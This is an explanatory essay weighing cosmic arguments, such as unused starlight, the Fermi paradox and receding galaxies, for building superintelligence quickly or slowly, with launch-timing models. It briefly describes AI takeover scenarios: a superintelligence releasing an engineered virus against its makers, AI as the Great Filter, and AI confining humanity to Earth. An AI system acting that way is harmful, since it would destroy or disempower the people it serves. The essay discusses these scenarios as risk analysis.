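# Cosmic-scale arguments for building superintelligence quickly, examined critically

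## What are the cosmic arguments about how fast to build AI?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. People who debate whether companies and governments should build it quickly or hold back mostly argue about the coming years, including what will happen to jobs and weapons, who will end up with power, and whether anyone can control the result. A smaller group of writers argues from facts and speculation about the wider universe. They point out that the energy of stars is going to waste, that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, or that alien civilisations may be hiding or heading this way. Most of them conclude that people should build AI quickly. Some conclude the opposite, and at least one of the arguments supports either conclusion about equally well.

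These ideas have some support among people who build AI. In 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within a week. Much of the press described this as a fight between "accelerationists", who want advanced AI as fast as possible, and effective altruists, who wanted to slow it down. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* described the dispute in cosmic terms.

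### Why superintelligence is the hinge

The date when someone builds superintelligence matters on a cosmic scale only if large-scale settlement of space follows soon afterwards. Several prominent people expect that it will. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, predicted humans would start to "colonize the galaxy" in 2030. Wilkins, in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, objected that the nearest star system is more than four light-years away, too far for even a ship at light speed to reach in the time left. That rules out arriving by 2030, but Hassabis predicted only that colonization would start then. Fortune (2026) later reported a looser schedule from him, with a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 or 15 years and travel to the stars eventually.

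Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft "a year or two into this process". *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, quotes her and splits the claim in two. The first part is that AIs may quickly leave human experts far behind once AI automates all of AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that such AIs could then build starships within a couple of years. That depends on how hard starships are to build, which almost nobody has tried to estimate. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg came closest. They took a 1980s design for self-replicating probes, added a procedure for dismantling planets, and argued from the physics that humanity could within decades launch a project to settle every galaxy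 it can reach. Epoch AI would like to see the same kind of engineering analysis with explicit assumptions about the AI workforce.

It is reasonable to guess that getting superintelligence a year earlier would also bring space settlement a year earlier, but little engineering work supports this. If the first ships depended mainly on something AI could not speed up, they would arrive much less than a year sooner.

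Superintelligence might also end humanity. Existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. If people survived for ever under an AI that never let them leave Earth, that would also be an existential catastrophe. The astronomer Michael Garrett describes how a superintelligence might treat its makers as a nuisance and release an engineered virus. Yet Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, also expects AI to be a key tool for settling other planets. Building superintelligence could therefore lead to either the best or the worst outcome. If developers who take longer to test and correct their systems run a lower risk of disaster, then hurrying means accepting a greater chance of losing the whole future in order to start it sooner. This argument depends on developers using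 the extra time to make AI safer, since otherwise a delay would only postpone that future.

### The five arguments

The oldest argument is that delay wastes the energy of unused stars. In its classic statement, *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) observed that suns are now "illuminating and heating empty rooms", when an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support enormous numbers of worthwhile lives. Every year of delay permanently loses some of those lives, which seems to make faster technology the best cause there is. But Bostrom concluded that safety should come first, because a delay would lose only a small share of those lives, while a catastrophe would lose them all.

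How much there is to lose depends on the reachable universe, the region that a ship leaving now near the speed of light could ever get to. This region is limited because the expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies far enough away recede too quickly for any ship to catch them. It contains billions of galaxies, and a few move out of reach each year.

Bostrom compared speed with safety by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of saving a million people has the same expected value as saving 10,000 for certain. When whole galaxies are at stake, even a small chance of gaining them has a very large expected value, and the cosmic arguments get much of their force from this.

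Whose welfare to include in the sum is an ethical question. The total view counts all welfare, including that of people who may never exist, while a person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On the total view, the loss from an extinction in 2100 includes the welfare of everyone who would have lived afterwards, possibly for billions of years. On a person-affecting view, the loss is only what the people alive in 2100 would have gone on to enjoy. Because people now alive are ageing, someone who cares only about them has a reason to hurry that, according to Bostrom, holders of the total view do not have.

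The other arguments start from the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the number of planets and the absence of any sign of other civilisations. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé cites figures of roughly two trillion galaxies and an Earth-sized planet in the zone where liquid water can exist around perhaps 22 per cent of Sun-like stars. He also mentions more than seventy-five proposed explanations for the paradox. Distance alone is a weak explanation, because a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would cross the Milky Way in about a million years, less than a ten-thousandth of the age of the universe. Probes that built copies of themselves could spread through the whole galaxy in a cosmically short time. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler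 Conjecture*, credits Michael Hart and Frank Tipler with the inference that probably nobody in our galaxy has ever launched such probes, because if anyone had, the probes would be here.

AI itself may be why we see no signs of other civilisations. Garrett suggests that civilisations develop superintelligence before they can live on more than one planet, and that it destroys them within a century or two of their becoming detectable. AI would then be the Great Filter, meaning whatever step or steps stop nearly all dead matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilisation. Garrett calls for strict international regulation, which in practice would tend to delay AI, and for faster progress in settling other planets.

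Naudé sees the same silence as a reason to speed up. According to the dark forest hypothesis, civilisations hide because any that is noticed is destroyed by another. Naudé argues from this that humanity may need superintelligence to detect such enemies and defend itself. *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much* (2024), an opinion article in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, also warned that halting AI could leave humanity defenceless against an alien AI.

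Naudé also argues for speed because rival civilisations may be expanding openly. Natural selection may favour civilisations that spread, and one that stays at home risks losing the resources around it, and eventually its independence, to one that expands. Hanson, Martin, McCarter and colleagues (2021) present the best-known model of such rivals in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness*. They estimate that "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast and prevent newcomers from arising in the space they hold, already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. The model contains no recommendations, and in *What Is At Stake?* Robin Hanson uses it to argue instead that a good part of the universe's future value was never under human control.

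The final argument is that we may be alone. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012) says that if the Galaxy holds no other technological civilisation, the future of intelligence in it depends on us. People who want to move fast take this as a duty to spread. Elon Musk announced the merger of his rocket company SpaceX with his AI company xAI as a mission to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). That goal is most compelling if there is no consciousness there already. Others see the same premise as a reason to move carefully, because a mistake could end the only consciousness there is. Garrett argues that the continued presence of consciousness in the universe may depend on regulating AI.

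### Reasoning from one's own existence

All of these arguments, including the one about unused stars, depend on how many other civilizations exist. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that the larger the region one counts, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled part of it first. We can't yet determine the number with telescopes, so some writers reason from the observation that we exist, using one of two rules. The two rules give different answers, as a coin toss shows.

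Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, she creates ten people, one in each of rooms 1 to 10. You wake up in one of the rooms and do not know its number. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Someone would wake up whichever way the coin fell, so waking up is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of tails stays at 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you give extra weight to hypotheses that contain more observers in your position. Tails produces ten times as many, so tails is ten times as likely as heads, with a probability of 10/11. *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* uses the same coin and defends that answer.

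Now you open the door and find that you are in room 1. Under SSA this is strong evidence for heads, because a randomly picked person would certainly be in room 1 if the coin landed heads, but would have only a one in ten chance of being there if it landed tails. The probability of heads therefore rises from 1/2 to 10/11. Under SIA the same discovery lowers the probability of tails from 10/11 to 1/2.

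The two rules favour different universes when applied to civilisations and dates in cosmic history instead of people and room numbers. SIA favours a universe that contains many civilisations in our situation. SSA does not favour a universe just for having more civilisations, but it counts against any hypothesis on which our place in history, such as an unusually early date, would be a fluke. It also requires deciding who counts as an observer, such as whether to include microbes or future AIs, and its conclusion can depend on that choice. Kipping, who works through the consequences of both rules, says that no definitive theory of such reasoning exists. An argument for building AI quickly is therefore weaker if it succeeds under only one of the rules.

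### Three tests

*Are the factual premises supported?* The arguments need quite different things to be true.

| Argument | Proponent | Pushes towards | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused stars | Bostrom, who rejects the call for speed | Speed | Settlement follows soon after superintelligence; the stars would otherwise stay unused |
| AI behind the silent sky | Garrett | Delay | Many civilisations reach advanced AI, and it stops nearly all of them from spreading |
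| Hidden hostile civilisations | Naudé | Speed | Attackers exist within range; superintelligence would help against them |
| Expanding rivals | Naudé | Speed | Others are spreading towards us; whoever arrives first keeps the territory |
| Human uniqueness | Musk for speed, Garrett for caution | Either | Nobody else exists within reach |

Some of these premises can't both be true. One argument assumes that humans are the only intelligent life in our part of the universe, while another assumes that hidden attackers are nearby. The arguments for speed therefore can't be added up as though they all held at once, and each should be weighted by the probability that its premises are true.

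Naudé warns that without human-level AI, humanity "may eventually face extinction" at the hands of an alien one. If so, that is a good reason not to ban such systems permanently, but a government that wanted ten more years of safety testing could still agree with all of it. An argument for building soon needs either a deadline or a loss that grows every year. Unused stars and galaxies taken by rivals are losses of that kind, while a hidden attacker implies at most an unknown deadline.

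The same question applies to arguments for delay. If AI destroys nearly every civilisation that builds it, waiting ten years helps only if people use them to do something those civilisations failed to do.

The effect of a one-year delay is easiest to judge as a fraction, k, the share of the attainable future lost for each year that expansion starts later. Raw totals help little because every total on this scale is enormous. Bostrom put the loss from delay at more than ten trillion potential lives per second, yet still judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If k were one in a million, a year's delay would have to lower existential risk by about one in a million to make up for the loss.

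That comparison leaves out the dangers of waiting. Background risk is the existential risk per year from everything except the launch of superintelligence, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It accumulates during a delay, so the delay has to reduce the risk from the launch by at least as much. The comparison also assumes the total view. On a person-affecting view, the main loss from a year's delay is the people who die that year whom superintelligence might have saved, and k does not measure that loss.

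## How much of the future does a year's delay lose?

Bostrom's figure of more than ten trillion lives lost per second is the cautious version of his estimate. The main version is about ten thousand trillion times larger. Both cover only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way, and assume a civilisation that already uses every star in it.

The main version counts simulated people. Bostrom takes the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars (ten trillion). He assumes that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so computers around all the stars could perform 10⁵⁵. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so these computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century is roughly three billion seconds,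 so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second. Bostrom gives it as about 10²⁹.

The cautious version leaves out simulated people. Suppose an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, somewhat more than live on Earth today. The supercluster could then support 10²³, and dividing that by the number of seconds in a century, as before, gives about 3 × 10¹³ lives a second.

Of these inputs, only the number of stars comes from astronomy. The 10⁴² figure comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury about computers built around stars, and it assumes a form of nanotechnology that nobody has developed. Bostrom says the figure for the brain could be too high, in which case more minds would fit. Nobody knows whether a simulated brain would have experiences at all. If it would not, only the cautious version is left, and that depends on the figure of 10¹⁰ people per star, which Bostrom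 assumes rather than derives. He also cites an estimate by Milan Ćirković of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, based on how fast the universe's entropy rises. Bostrom sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could have made good use of everything now going to waste.

The estimates run from 10²³ to 10⁴⁶ lives a century, a range so wide that they are nearly useless as a measure of the absolute loss. The fraction of the future lost is much easier to estimate, because the number of lives a star can support affects the lives lost and the lives still to come equally, and so cancels. Bostrom's trade of 10 million years' delay for a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk implies such a fraction. The trade makes sense if the future lasts at least a billion years, in which case a year's delay loses at most one part in a billion.

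### How expansion puts galaxies out of reach

That calculation leaves out the expansion of space, which carries galaxies permanently out of reach. The further away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes, and beyond a certain distance it recedes faster than light. Davis (2026) explains in *The Expanding Universe* that this does not violate relativity, because the space between us and the galaxy is growing and the galaxy isn't moving through space at that speed.

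A light signal we send can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light, because expansion also carries the signal along. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord says that even astrophysicists mistakenly treat all such galaxies as unreachable. He calculates that recession passes the speed of light at a distance of 14.4 billion light years, while the reachable universe extends to 16.5 billion.

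To see how acceleration sets this limit, imagine a map of the galaxies as they are today, and a ship crossing it at practically the speed of light. Once all distances have doubled, a year of travel takes the ship only half as far across the map as it did at the start. In the standard model of cosmology, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years, so the ship's progress across the map halves every 12 billion years. Like the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, the total never passes a certain value, however long the journey lasts. In symbols, the greatest distance is

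R = c ∫ dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future,

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of space at time t compared with its size today. If the 12-billion-year doubling already held exactly, R would be 17.3 billion light years. Space is at present growing slightly faster than that, which brings the answer down to Ord's 16.5 billion.

About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Each year of delay shortens the distance a ship can cover by one light year, measured on today's map. Davis calculates that light from the galaxies now passing out of reach has stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength on the way here. Astronomers can still see these galaxies as they were billions of years ago, but no ship leaving from now on could reach them.

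### From galaxies to a fraction

A sphere of radius R has a volume of 4πR³/3 and a surface area of 4πR². Taking a layer one light year thick off the surface removes 4πR² cubic light years, or 3/R of the volume. This is k, the fraction lost per year of delay. With R at 16.5 billion light years, k is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives distances that imply a radius of 16.7 billion light years, which yields the same k to two digits. Ord rounds k to one part in five billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The loss is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second.

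Longer delays lose roughly in proportion at first, as Ord's figures show.

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together |

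Counting galaxies this way values a galaxy reached at the last possible moment as much as one reached early. Suppose instead that value builds up for every year people live in a galaxy, until a fixed end date such as when the stars burn out. A year's delay then also loses a year of use from every galaxy that ships still reach. The total value depends on the volume settled multiplied by the time spent there, which grows with the fourth power of the distance ships cover before the end date. The fraction lost per year becomes 4/R, where R is now that distance. With the same 16.7 billion light years, this is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, hardly different from the earlier figure. An earlier end date matters more. If useful settlement had to stop after a billion years, ships would cover at most about a billion light years, and k would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

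An end date that early looks unlikely if settlers depend on starlight. Ord calculates that ships near light speed would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion, while the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

### Why the fraction decides the comparison

Each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, while a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction loses, on average, a millionth of 20 billion galaxies, or 20,000. A delay that removed that chance would therefore be worthwhile even if it lasted 5,000 years. This would still hold if each galaxy could support a thousand times more people than anyone supposed, because the losses from delay and extinction would both grow a thousandfold. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives this as the reason why receding galaxies do not call for a "grand strategy of haste".

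He applies the same reasoning to other uses of the time. A year's wait would make up for the loss if it improved what people achieve in each galaxy by one part in five billion. Making the ships faster by one part in fifteen billion would also be enough, because the volume they can reach grows with the cube of their speed.

The absolute count matters when the alternative doesn't affect the size of the future. If someone had to choose between speeding up space settlement by a year and curing a disease that kills a million people, three galaxies would easily outweigh a million lives on the total view. The fraction is the right measure for a choice between speed and safety because both options affect the same future.

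### Starlight, slow ships and no ships

Starlight may be only a minor part of what is going to waste, despite the image of suns heating empty rooms. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into radiation over its life. Ord mentions that matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, more than 80 times as much. For a civilisation that could extract energy this way, a year of unused sunlight would be about one part in a trillion of what the star could provide.

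If starlight is the only energy anyone can ever use, the loss is larger. The Sun has about five billion years left, so each year it uses up roughly one part in five billion of its remaining light, which happens to be about the same as the loss from expansion. Small red stars lose a far smaller fraction each year and bright, short-lived stars a far larger one, though new stars are still forming to replace those that burn out. A reasonable guess for starlight as a whole is between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹ a year, in addition to the loss from expansion.

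Stored energy might even become more useful over time. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which falls with the temperature. The universe is cooling, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a joule could eventually power up to 10³⁰ times as much computation as it can today. Ord notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have disputed the benefit of waiting. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, the starlight that goes unused today hardly matters to a civilisation whose aim is computation. But that civilisation would still have to reach the matter before cosmic expansion carried it out of reach, so the 3/R loss remains.

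Slower ships would reach far less matter, but k would change little. At a tenth of light speed, they would reach a tenth of the distance and a thousandth of the matter. But a year's delay would also shorten their reach by only a tenth of a light year, so the fraction lost is again 3/R. Ord finds that this holds down to about 2 per cent of light speed, provided the ships maintain their speed. A coasting ship slows down relative to the galaxies it passes as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that ships launched at 50 per cent of light speed would reach about a thirty-sixth of the matter available at 99 per cent. Ord's rule would give about an eighth, and coasting probably explains the difference. Below about 0.2 per cent of light speed, ships starting from Earth could not escape the Milky Way. Gravity holds the galaxy together, so expansion would put none of its matter out of their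 reach, and delay would lose only the fuel its stars burn in the meantime.

Settling other stars might also be impossible, in which case a year's delay would lose whatever superintelligence could have added to one year of life in the solar system. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so even if life without superintelligence were worth nothing, the delay would lose about a billionth of the future's value. That fraction is several times larger than Ord's, but it applies to a far smaller future.

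In all these cases, k is roughly a number between one and four divided by the number of years for which the future can go on growing or being used. It becomes large only if the future is short. If humanity were going to last just 10,000 years whatever it did, a year's delay could lose one part in 10,000. Rivals who were about to claim the same galaxies would also raise k.

### Could fading dark energy change the answer?

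Ord's horizon depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeping the same density forever. In March 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, presented evidence that dark energy is weakening. Cosmologists disagree sharply about this. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is "very convinced". George Efstathiou of Cambridge told Schilling that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and that he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong.

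Work published in 2026 has left the question open. In September, Lea (2026) reported in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* on a catalogue of exploding stars that also points to a change. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined supernovae, galaxy maps, the bending of light by matter and the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Their result lies 3.0 standard deviations from constant dark energy, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 370 tries. They call this a weak preference, and physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery. In *SPT-3G D1* (2026), two of the three main supernova samples give a gap of less than three standard deviations.

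Some of the original evidence that dark energy is changing may have come from a small set of nearby supernovae. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, reports that leaving out 194 of them removed nearly all of that evidence from an analysis of DESI's first-year data. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the three-year galaxy data, combined with measurements of the radiation from the Big Bang, favour a change even without supernovae.

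The horizon depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord explains that the expansion keeps accelerating, and the reachable universe stays finite, as long as w remains below −1/3. Abbott and colleagues' best estimate of w today is −0.82, well below that threshold. In their formula, w rises as space expands. If the formula held in the future, w would rise above −1/3 once distances had increased by about 77 per cent, which is billions of years away. But extending the formula this way is a guess, since they fitted it only to the past.

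If the acceleration ends, the horizon may vanish. In the model of *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026), ordinary matter eventually dominates the expansion again and the integral for R grows without limit. Every galaxy would then stay within reach forever, and starting later would only delay arrival. The part of k that comes from expansion would fall to zero. Ord doubts that this would make the usable future infinite, because most matter may decay before anyone reaches it and other civilisations would eventually block further expansion.

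Dark energy could also fade so far that the universe collapses. Gialamas studies a model in which this eventually happens if the lowest possible energy of a certain field is negative, and finds a 93.8 per cent probability that it is. That number holds only within the model and under his starting assumptions, and the best-fitting version of the model falls in the other 6.2 per cent. It also needs an extremely small starting value for the field, which nobody has explained. The calculation gives no date for the collapse. By the 4/R rule, a collapse 20 billion years away would make k about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is the value it already has. For k to reach one in a million, the end would have to come within about four million years, and none of these studies suggests it will come that soon.

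## Is an earlier start worth a higher risk of catastrophe?

If a year's delay loses only 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe, then on the total view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about 55 million years (one percentage point divided by the annual loss). Bostrom's figure of 10 million years was therefore cautious.

The more pessimistic someone is about survival, the longer the delay they should accept for each percentage point added to its probability. If humanity has only a 50 per cent chance of a long future, raising that chance by one percentage point increases the expected value of that future by 2 per cent, which is worth about 110 million years of delay.

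Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could simplify their goal to "Minimize existential risk!" That doesn't settle whether to go slowly, because background risk accumulates during a delay. Deciding when to launch superintelligence requires weighing the risk of launching against both the background risk and the galaxies lost by waiting.

### A model of when to launch

Suppose developers could launch superintelligence in any year t, counting from today. As a fraction of what a perfectly safe launch today would bring, the expected value of the future is

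V(t) = (1 − kt) × e^(−bt) × (1 − r(t)).

Here 1 − kt is the share of the attainable future that remains after t years. Background risk is b per year, so e^(−bt) is the chance that humanity lasts until the launch. The chance that the launch itself ends in catastrophe is r(t). In the model, a successful launch ends the background risk, and settlement follows after the same interval no matter when the launch happens.

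Waiting a little longer loses value at a rate of k + b a year. It gains value as r falls, and the gain is in proportion to 1 − r, the chance of success so far. So waiting pays as long as

−r′(t) / (1 − r(t)) > k + b,

where −r′(t) is the speed at which the launch risk is falling.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the launch risk starts at 10 per cent and shrinks continuously at a rate of 10 per cent of its current value a year, while background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. A launch today would have a 90 per cent chance of success. Waiting one year cuts the launch risk by almost a percentage point and adds about a tenth of a point of background risk, so the overall odds improve. Later years help less, because 10 per cent of a smaller risk is a smaller reduction. After about 23 years, the launch risk is down to 1 per cent, and waiting another year would add more risk than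 it removed. Humanity's chance of surviving both the 23-year wait and the launch is 96.7 per cent.

Including k in this calculation shortens the best wait by about one minute. If k were a thousand times larger, including it would shorten the wait by about 16 hours. The other inputs change the best wait by decades.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Launch risk at that point |
|---|---|---|
| As in the illustration | 23 years | 1.0% |
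| Background risk of 0.01% a year | 46 years | 0.1% |
| Background risk of 1% a year | 11 months | 9.1% |
| Launch risk starts at 50% | 39 years | 1.0% |
| Launch risk shrinks by 2% of itself a year | 37 years | 4.8% |
| Launch risk shrinks by 1% of itself a year | 9.5 years | 9.1% |
| Launch risk shrinks by 0.5% of itself a year | None | 10% |

The wait is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Faster progress can shorten it, because developers finish the most valuable work sooner. Very slow progress also means a short wait or none, because background risk then grows faster than the launch risk falls.

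Binder analysed the same trade-off in 2021 without the k term. In that model, when background risk b is constant and launch risk r shrinks at a steady rate c, developers should launch once r falls to b/(b + c). If background risk never drops below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, because waiting for ever makes extinction certain. Binder was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

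Binder also pointed out that a government cares about its own survival as well as humanity's. If it puts its yearly chance of destruction at 1 per cent, then under the formula it should launch at a risk of 9 per cent, when 1 per cent would be right for humanity as a whole. Publishing a safety technique could then raise the total risk by making a launch acceptable to that government too early. But this would happen only if something else would otherwise have held the government back until the risk was lower still.

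Even the natural risk of extinction is probably larger than k. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord gives the typical lifespan of a species as roughly a million years, which corresponds to an extinction risk of about one in a million a year, more than 5,000 times k. For humans, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the natural risk is below one in 870,000 a year. Waiting a year therefore probably loses far more to asteroids and supervolcanoes than to receding galaxies, and most people who study existential risk think the dangers humans have created are much larger than either.

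### Does waiting make AI safer?

Nobody has measured r(t). The 10 per cent in the illustration is close to what many AI researchers guess for AI as a whole. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put it above 10 per cent. These guesses cover the whole course of AI development, not the danger of a launch today. They also give no rate of improvement, and the respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress over the next five years would be better for humanity.

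Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks more time would lower the risk. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and rejected the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In the model's terms, Amodei believes that r can fall a long way and that developers' decisions determine how quickly.

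Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness would make things worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a few months of careful engineering might barely lower r. That could support a much longer wait, as in the table's row for 2 per cent, or no wait at all if research hardly helps with the problem.

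*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly a society should adopt a technology like generative AI while it is still learning about the dangers. In the model, the best course is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The model concerns misuse and economic harm, from which a society can recover and learn. With superintelligence, the worst mistake might leave nobody to learn from it, so the learning has to come from weaker systems and from research done before the launch.

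A pause could even raise the risk of catastrophe. If companies kept buying computers while they paused research, the eventual launch of superintelligence might be more sudden than without the pause. A delay that moves researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer is therefore easier to justify than one that only stops work.

### Could faster progress be safer?

In the timing model, a successful launch removes background risk, which already gives speed some value. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell, an economist, and Aschenbrenner, an AI investor, make the more ambitious argument that speeding up technology in general lowers total existential risk.

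They start from the danger of being at a given level of technology. For example, a society that can engineer pathogens but can't yet produce vaccines quickly faces a certain risk every year until it improves. If A is the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly risk at that level, the total risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). The division by dA/dt, the speed of progress, reflects the time spent at each level. Doubling the speed halves that time, and so halves the risk that people face there. It doesn't matter that a faster society reaches the most dangerous levels sooner, because a slower society would have to pass through the same levels eventually.

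If total risk over all time is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and temporarily speeding up progress can't make it more likely. If total risk is finite, speeding up lowers it. Stopping for ever at a level of technology that carries any danger makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

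Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the danger could fall towards zero along what they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, named after a pattern in which pollution first rises with economic growth and later falls. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a government becomes willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their main model, it gives up enough only if doubling a person's consumption more than halves the value they place on each further dollar. If that value falls more slowly, the danger never fades fast enough and catastrophe is certain.

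They also run a numerical example with a risk today of 0.1 per cent a year, which matches a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. In this example, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a proportional gain of 1.1 per cent, some six million times the share of the reachable universe that ten years of cosmic expansion removes. The benefit of speed in this argument therefore comes almost entirely from avoiding danger rather than from the unused stars.

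By the same calculation, a ten-year delay to AI would be worthwhile only if it lowered the launch risk by at least roughly one percentage point. In the illustration above, a ten-year delay lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 3.7 per cent.

### Replies to the argument for growth

Much of the danger from superintelligence may come from building it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and they accept that their main result doesn't cover it. Suppose researchers finish a given series of experiments in half the time. The total danger stays the same if the danger per year doubles, but it rises if the danger per year more than doubles, perhaps because safety teams can't keep up.

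Good policy can make speed safer even here if one safety measure covers many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases helps protect against outbreaks from any number of biology laboratories at once, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety includes both kinds of measure. A method for detecting deception might work on many models, but someone still has to test each model separately.

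Safety may also depend on things that don't speed up when technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies improve on a fixed timetable while technology makes the world steadily more dangerous. Humanity then has a chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly enough, but catastrophe is certain if growth exceeds a threshold. Similarly, in the timing model, r can fall over time whether or not AI becomes more capable.

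Governments may also not behave as the Kuznets curve requires. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift towards safety. A reply to Aschenbrenner's first draft, in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, makes the same objection in more detail, arguing that countries spend on dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that this fear doesn't go away as they get richer. This is a serious problem for applying the result to AI, since the companies and countries developing it are already rich and compete intensely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that others consider present policy far from optimal, and say that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could overturn their conclusion.

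In slides presenting *Existential Risk and Growth* to economists, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) list three things someone must believe to want faster AI on these grounds. They are that AI speeds up technology across the board, that the danger comes mainly from the state of technology or else rises not much faster than the speed of development, and that policymakers balance consumption against safety well. They add that the argument has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular parts of AI development. Most proposals to delay superintelligence would slow only particular parts, leaving vaccine research and most existing uses of AI alone.

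The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, takes this much further. It quotes the new version and tells executives that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the quoted passage allows for faster growth to increase transition risk, which can make the safest growth rate finite. That rate could be above zero and still be well below the present one. The paper therefore offers a strong argument against stopping technology permanently, but a much weaker one against delaying a single dangerous step.

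### What if progress also brings the end forward?

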